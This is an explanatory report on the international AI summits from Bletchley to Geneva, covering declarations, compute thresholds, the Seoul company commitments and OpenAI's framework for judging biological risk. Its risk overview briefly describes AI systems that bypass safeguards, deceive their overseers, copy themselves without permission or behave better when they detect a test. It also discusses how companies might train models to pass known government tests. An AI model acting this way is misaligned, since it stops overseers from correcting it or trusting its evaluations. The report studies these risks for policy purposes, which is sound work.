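# Frontier AI risk at the international AI summits, and what governments did afterwards

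## What the AI summits are, and the ideas they rely on

The international AI summits are meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the opportunities and dangers of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth. At Bletchley, governments named catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems as a common concern. In Seoul, developers agreed to set limits for themselves, and in Paris and New Delhi the agenda shifted to adoption and investment.

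| Date | Official name | Host | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France (Paris) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
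| 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | None yet |

The New Delhi dates are the official ones, from Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The wider programme ran from 16 to 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The Geneva dates come from digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Each host picks its own name and theme, so the "safety" summit became an "action" summit and then an "impact" summit. The Swiss government has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

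### Declarations, treaties, statutes, commitments and standards

A summit declaration is a political statement that officials negotiate by consensus and governments endorse. No court or regulator can penalise a government that later ignores it. Canada's Department of Justice describes a declaration as a generally non-binding text that states do not sign and ratify, but that may carry political or moral force.

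Joining a summit declaration is therefore easy. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the number of endorsers in New Delhi as 88 countries and international organisations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Its list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all six of those governments accept is unlikely to require much of any of them.

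A treaty binds the states that join it, but a document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty. The guide of the United Nations Treaty Collection treats the title as only a hint of what the document's makers intended. In 2026 a committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, drafted guidance on how to tell a treaty from a non-binding agreement. The committee's chair explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) that the test is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. An express statement in the text that it is not binding is normally enough to show that they did not. Without one, lawyers weigh the wording, the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct together, case by case.

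The Bletchley and Seoul declarations contain nothing about their legal status, so readers have to infer it from the wording. The Bletchley text uses "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage" where a treaty would normally use "shall", and in it the governments recognised that their "approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This suggests that the declaration is not binding. The evidence for the later texts is more direct. EU member states approved the Paris statement as an "NBI", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The abbreviation stands for "non-binding instrument", which EU officials wrote in full when describing the New Delhi text in a Council paper held by the Austrian Parliament as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

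The member states needed two days to approve the Paris statement. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has taken much longer. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty of its kind, and 21 parties had signed it by June 2026. Signatories must also ratify it to be bound, which means giving formal consent, usually after a vote in parliament. The EU signed in September 2024 and ratified twenty months later, in May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The United Kingdom and the United States signed on the same day as the EU, but the database shows no ratification by any party other than the EU and no date on which the convention takes effect.

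Even a treaty in force usually affects companies only through domestic law, because it binds states. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators enforce it. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through its AI Act, which is a statute in this sense.

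Sixteen companies made joint commitments in Seoul, which the governance database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies used firmer verbs ("undertake", "will") than the governments did, but they described the commitments as voluntary and allowed for later changes to their approaches if they explained the changes publicly. A legislature can make such commitments legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described media reports that the British government intended to do this through a bill. The government has not introduced the bill.

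Technical standards describe how to do a task, for example how to organise a company's management of AI risks. Experts write them through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies can choose whether to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. The Seoul signatories promised to take international standards into account, but not to meet them.

### Frontier AI and training compute

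The safety work at the summits concerns frontier AI. At Bletchley, governments used the term for general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of task) that are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. They also applied it to some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include a specialised biology model. The companies in Seoul used the term only for general-purpose systems.

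The models that fit this definition change as new ones are released. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field when governments met at Bletchley, is nowhere near the frontier three years later. This is convenient for a declaration, since the text never goes out of date, but awkward for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to its next model, and "most advanced" depends on what its competitors release.

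Some legislatures have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Its size depends mainly on two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from which the model learns. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction. It takes part in about four more while the training program works out how to correct the error. Hence the usual estimate:

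operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest rules on models in the EU's AI Act of 2024, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier AI law of 2025.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. If our 500-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would drop to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

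Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can calculate training compute in advance, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. But compute measures the number of operations used in training rather than the model's ability. As training methods improve, developers get more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to represent a higher level of ability.

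### Three kinds of severe risk

Deliberate misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack. Ministers in Seoul gave the example of a model that helps non-state groups develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons (statement reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending it. The ministers had in mind systems that bypass their safeguards, deceive the people overseeing them, or copy themselves without permission.

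Broad social damage builds up through large-scale use of AI. Examples include disinformation that distorts public debate, discrimination in hiring or lending, and loss of privacy. The damage may not be traceable to any single incident.

These differences affect who can look for the danger, and when. A developer can check before release whether its model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. It can also test for deception or resistance to being switched off, but less reliably, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Laboratory tests can't reveal a model's effect on an election, which appears only after millions of people have started using the model, often alongside its competitors.

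The vocabulary is not fully settled. Governments at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without giving a number of deaths or a sum of money, but some later laws set a figure. In EU law, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while people elsewhere use the phrase for broad social and economic effects.

### From self-assessment to binding rule

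Under developer self-assessment, the company that builds a model also tests it, judges the risk and decides whether to go ahead. This is practical because the company has the model before anyone else, knows how its engineers trained it and employs many of the people who can design the tests. But it also stands to lose money, and perhaps its position among competitors, if it decides not to go ahead.

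Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The companies also judge whether they meet these thresholds, since they promised to continue only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Governments could have a say in setting the thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

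Four steps lead from self-assessment to a binding rule: the company tests its models, it publishes the results, an outsider checks them, and a regulator can require the company to act or to stop.

The public has to take a company's word for its testing unless the company publishes something it can be held to. This is usually a safety framework, which lists the severe risks the company tests for, the limits it has set and what it will do when a model reaches them. Several companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, before the first summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the non-profit evaluator METR. Companies still choose what to disclose in them, and the signatories in Seoul kept the right to withhold details that would increase risk or, within limits, give away commercial secrets.

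In an outside check, someone other than the developer examines the model as well as the paperwork. Leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed this with AI companies on the second day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. Several governments have since set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to regulate. An evaluator with no legal right of access can test only the version the company provides, for as long as the company allows, and cannot delay a release because of what it finds. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments, but they did not promise an outside check in every case.

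Part of the decision leaves the company only when a regulator is involved. The power to compel lets a regulator demand documents, access or corrections. The power to stop is stronger, since it lets the regulator keep a model off the market or have it withdrawn. EU rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

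A legislature does not have to go through the links in order. For instance, it can legally require companies to publish their safety frameworks but leave the judgement about risk to the companies, by giving nobody the power to block a model.

By December 2026 the governments from the early summits were at very different points along this chain. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and Japan all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration. In Seoul their ministers also recognised a role for governments in setting up domestic frameworks to manage frontier AI risks. The EU now has enforceable rules for the most capable models, while the United Kingdom has no statute on them. In the United States some states have legislated but Congress has not. South Korea and Japan have each passed an AI law of their own design. The Bletchley wording on national circumstances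 allowed governments to take different approaches, but it cannot explain why each chose the one it did, because it gave them all the same freedom.

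## Bletchley Park, 2023: governments name catastrophic risk

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak wanted to know why they had signed a statement that ranked the danger from AI alongside that of pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit Britain was already planning for November, and each agreed to let British officials test his company's latest models before release. No other country had yet obtained such a promise from the leading developers.

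### Why the summit was about frontier AI

Sunak's officials focused the summit on two risks rather than on AI in general. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, names these as misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. It argues that they were urgent because new models were arriving quickly and their abilities could be hard to predict, even for the people building them. Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international forums, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. They also wanted a small meeting of around 100 people.

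A new forum had a diplomatic advantage too, because the existing ones consisted mainly of rich countries. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted nine countries at Bletchley, including China, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. On the closing day, Sunak (2023) recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him that China would never agree to a text.

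The term "frontier AI" came partly from the industry. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere. That same month, four companies launched an industry body for frontier models, which they defined as models that "exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that such a term constantly shifts and exempts every model already in use. The governments at Bletchley instead wrote "match or exceed", which covered the best models already on sale, but the definition would still shift as models improved.

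### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. In it, they divided the dangers of frontier AI into deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The governments said both dangers arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

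They were "especially concerned" about two domains, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration puts disinformation a step lower, as an existing problem that frontier systems "may amplify", although IT Pro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* presented all three as key areas of risk.

The declaration's best-known sentence begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It gives no estimate of how likely such harm is or when it might happen. According to CSIS, the official account of the discussions described the models of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled" and as posing no existential risk, meaning no threat to humanity's survival. So the governments were naming a danger they expected from later models. Even so, the United States and China had both endorsed the sentence, and Sunak called the declaration the first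 international statement on the nature of these risks.

The governments said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, especially where a system is "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Developers were to meet it through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", but the governments did not say to whom they must answer. The governments encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about companies' plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but did not ask for the test results. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI risk at Cambridge, thought the governments had correctly placed responsibility on rich technology companies and the states that house them. He also thought that academics, civil society and governments would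 have to oversee the companies' policies.

The agenda for frontier risk had two parts. First, governments would work together to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. This soon led to a commission for an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Second, governments would build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" here means that each government would make its own policies.

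Other phrases gave governments the same freedom. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, where "as appropriate" qualifies only the commitment to act. That phrase occurs three times in the text. "National circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" occurs twice, once about how countries classify risks and once about their policies. Where governments mentioned regulation, they asked countries to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The EU was then completing its AI Act, while Sunak's government favoured light regulation, and both could endorse this text without changing course. So many governments probably would not have agreed to a less flexible text. The only future date in the declaration is 2024, the year in which they looked forward to meeting again.

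### The first round of self-assessment

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection joined the exercise late.

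On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of good practices for comparison. It covers nine areas, including security, research on risks, labels for AI-generated material and checks on training data. The most demanding area is "responsible capability scaling". A company that follows it sets risk thresholds in advance, decides which safeguards each threshold requires, and prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are missing. Officials wanted thresholds specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. They also suggested that companies tell the government when a model reached a threshold.

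None of this was compulsory. Officials wrote that they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that companies were "best placed" to judge which practices applied to them. Each company therefore chose the relevant practices itself and then gave its own account of how well it followed them.

Within days, 15 outside researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, governance, security and forecasting scored the companies' policies. The group, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, split the government's list into 42 practices. They gave each company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

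| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

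The weights in Meta's row are the trained model's parameters. Meta gave them away for some of its models, and a company that does this can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

None of the six companies met the practice most directly relevant to a catastrophe, preparing for worst-case misuse, which included being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly.

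The percentages are less exact than they look. A "maybe" counted as half, so a company that earned one on every practice would score 50%, ahead of Meta, without clearly meeting any of them. Anthropic's 82% therefore does not mean that it met 82% of the practices, although the reviewers summarised it that way. All practices counted equally, so preparing to pause a dangerous project carried no more weight than any other item. The reviewers, who called their work a rapid review, marked documents and had no means of checking what the companies did.

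The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, published a harsher review. In its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares gave all six companies an F. He judged whether the policies would keep anyone safe, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared them with the government's list. The two rankings still largely matched, with Anthropic first and Amazon and Meta last.

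Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely for MIRI, noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes, whereas DeepMind gave the example of a user assembling a bioweapon. But he doubted that written answers could settle much. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't say whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious assessment would have to look at the companies' track records.

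Soares also criticised the government's list for leaving out independent risk assessments. This is only partly fair, since officials did recommend outside evaluators and audits. But he wanted to go further, with a standing panel of actuaries, the specialists who price risk for insurers, whose estimates would help decide whether a company could continue.

### Testing before release

On the second day, Sunak told the closing session that until then only the developers had tested new models for safety, and added, "That must change." He announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing models before release. In a nine-country survey that the British government published before the summit, most respondents in every country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore.

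The participating governments were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the declaration the day before, but it is not on the list of governments, and neither are India, Brazil or any of the African countries that attended. The group may have been smaller because the tests were to cover national security risks.

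The statement promised less than Sunak's speech. According to the UK government's record of the session, governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results where it was safe. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. No company committed to hand over a particular model, wait for a government's findings or act on them.

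Each government's role was also limited to models "developed within their countries", and eight of the ten companies were American. The other two were Mistral, which is French, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. The participants added that countries where a model is used remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. But Britain's access to models depended on promises Sunak had obtained from companies in May, and at the summit he thanked them for agreeing to deepen that access.

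Those promises were vague. Sunak had announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access", but TIME later reported that nobody had settled the technical terms. British officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the models much more deeply than by questioning them through a chat window. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

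The tests therefore ran on the companies' own computers, and officials worried that employees would watch. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed to enter no classified information. For example, instead of asking about a dangerous virus, a tester asked for detailed advice on a harmless one that requires the same skills.

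By January 2025 the UK's new AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out. The institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could rarely judge what the testing had achieved.

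There is some evidence that the institute's testing made models safer. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Sunak had hoped for this kind of result, which did not require a law.

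But the arrangement lasted only as long as the companies and their own government wanted it to. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first letting the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, test it, though comparable American bodies did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited the Financial Times for this and added that Anthropic had not explained the decision. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, so withholding access may have been a single company's choice.

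Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The reason quoted was "Because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing before release would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Both governments could find support in the 2023 statement, which gave a role to both the country that develops a model and the countries that use it, but had no rule about which country should review a model first.

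### Present harms and future catastrophe

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO were among the signatories. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) contains the main passages of the letter.

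The signatories complained that the summit was spending its time on speculation about remote dangers when AI was already harming people. Their examples were workers fired by algorithms, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance. They also objected that the frontier systems under discussion were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while the people most affected had little say. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not on the guest list at Bletchley.

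The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, took up the first complaint on 1 November at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger millions of people and demanded global action. She then asked whether it was also "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

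The British government replied that other forums were already working on these problems and that one short meeting could not cover everything. Its discussion paper for the summit did include social harms, alongside misuse and loss of control. The declaration also covers everyday harms before it turns to frontier AI. Its third paragraph discusses risks in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice, and lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. Governments called all of these "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency of addressing them".

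This paragraph shows that the governments did not ignore present harms, but it committed them to nothing new. They welcomed work on everyday harms elsewhere, while their own two-part agenda covered only frontier risk. Whether that amounts to neglect depends on what happened elsewhere. EU legislators were already completing a law that covers hiring and credit decisions as well as the most capable models. In Britain, however, the Open Rights Group said public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale.

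The letter's signatories showed that the organisers had excluded most of them from the summit, but not that concern about catastrophe had taken money or staff away from work on discrimination or surveillance. Work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms can support each other, and the signatories themselves argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

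Their complaint about corporate power is better supported. Company researchers helped define the term the summit relied on, the government told companies that they were best placed to decide which safety practices applied to them, and officials dropped a request for deeper access to stay on good terms with the companies. But a focus on frontier AI places the heaviest expectations on a few very large companies and spares smaller ones. Fear of catastrophe also does not make people trust those large companies. Soares, who expected human extinction if development continued, judged their policies more severely than anyone else in the debate. Harris, who wanted more attention to present harms, warned that without regulation some technology companies put profit before public safety, and called for legislation.

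## Seoul, 2024: developers agree to set their own limits

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Before Bletchley, British officials had asked a handful of companies for their safety policies and let each choose which practices applied to it. In Seoul the companies all accepted the same text, and each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris.

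Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, noted that most Chinese developers were absent. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed later, as did the American companies Nvidia and Magic. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government added all four to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

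### The eight paragraphs

The text, which AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What part outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The company considers their test results "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | "Trusted actors" give input, including the home government "as appropriate" |
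| III | To explain how it will choose safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | None |
| IV | To have a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, including not developing or releasing it | None |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | The company takes account of international standards |
| VI | To assign responsibility, staff and money, and keep its internal governance under review | None |
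| VII | To publish how it carries out paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions | Trusted actors may receive details that the public does not |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework | Whatever part the company gives them, "if at all" |

The company makes the decision at every step, including how much to publish.

Most of the other paragraphs depend on the thresholds in paragraph II. The companies agreed to explain how they chose each threshold and to give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company could choose what to measure. One might set its limit by capability, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Another might set it by estimated risk, such as the chance that its model contributes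 to a mass-casualty attack within a year. Testers can check a capability limit more easily, but it leaves open how much danger is acceptable, which a risk limit specifies. The difficulty with a risk limit is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure well. Both approaches satisfy paragraph II, and an outsider would struggle to tell which company was more cautious.

The strongest promise, in Paragraph IV, is that "in the extreme", a company will not develop or release a model at all if no safeguards can keep the risk below its thresholds. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement and noted that companies from China and the UAE had also made it. But the promise takes effect only if the company itself concludes that its safeguards are inadequate, and a company that overestimated them would never reach that conclusion. A company could also raise a threshold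 before its next model, as long as it published its reasons.

Governments have a smaller role in the commitments than it first appears, because the companies defined a "home government" as that of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was Google), so the British government was not the home government of any of them, although it had helped to secure the commitments.

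There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 on four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. According to Politico, three had not yet given the British institute access. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

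The Carnegie Endowment offered a better defence of the commitments. It saw them as a flexible way to get companies to disclose what they do, which might lead to an informal industry consensus, but not as a substitute for regulation.

### From threshold to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure for one danger, AI help with biological weapons, shows how much room the commitments leave. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers this danger in some detail. OpenAI published this second version in April 2025 and was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, shows how the framework's main steps work in practice.

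OpenAI first decides which dangers to track. A danger must be capable of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself meet these criteria. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI removed political persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

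It then sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have got from the tools available in 2021. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens that American health authorities place in their most serious class. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful", so the High threshold depends largely on how its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, interprets the word.

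The same committee decides whether a model needs testing when this is unclear. Every model that needs testing goes through automated tests. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. OpenAI sets the pass marks in advance. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

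OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, lists separate biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI also ran more exploratory tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of one in which the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. It used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, designed by the outside group Sequitur Research, the model had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory procedure on three harmless organisms. Tests like these measure skills a weapon-maker would need, but they do not directly show whether a novice could build a weapon, and nobody could responsibly run an experiment that would.

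The committee reaches its verdict by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so it can be more or less cautious than the scores require. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that in July 2025 the company "decided to treat" a new product as High for biology, wording that describes a choice rather than a measurement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities.

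OpenAI sets the threshold between its High and Critical ratings. A High rating means that it must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical rating would have required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

For a High model, staff write a second report on the safeguards. They can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under pressure, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trusted people have access. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI lists examples of suitable safeguards but warns against treating them as a checklist. It does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable.

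Outside testers can help fix problems before a model is released. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, describes one case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested several versions, including some without the classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous biological requests. An early version without classifiers rarely refused when testers asked for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second line of defence. But under its framework, OpenAI arranges outside tests only if it thinks a model warrants them and when they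 are "available and feasible", and it gives the testers no vote on the release.

OpenAI's committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The main check on the chief executive is also internal. The board, which has its own safety committee, can reverse a decision.

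OpenAI's own rules also let it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

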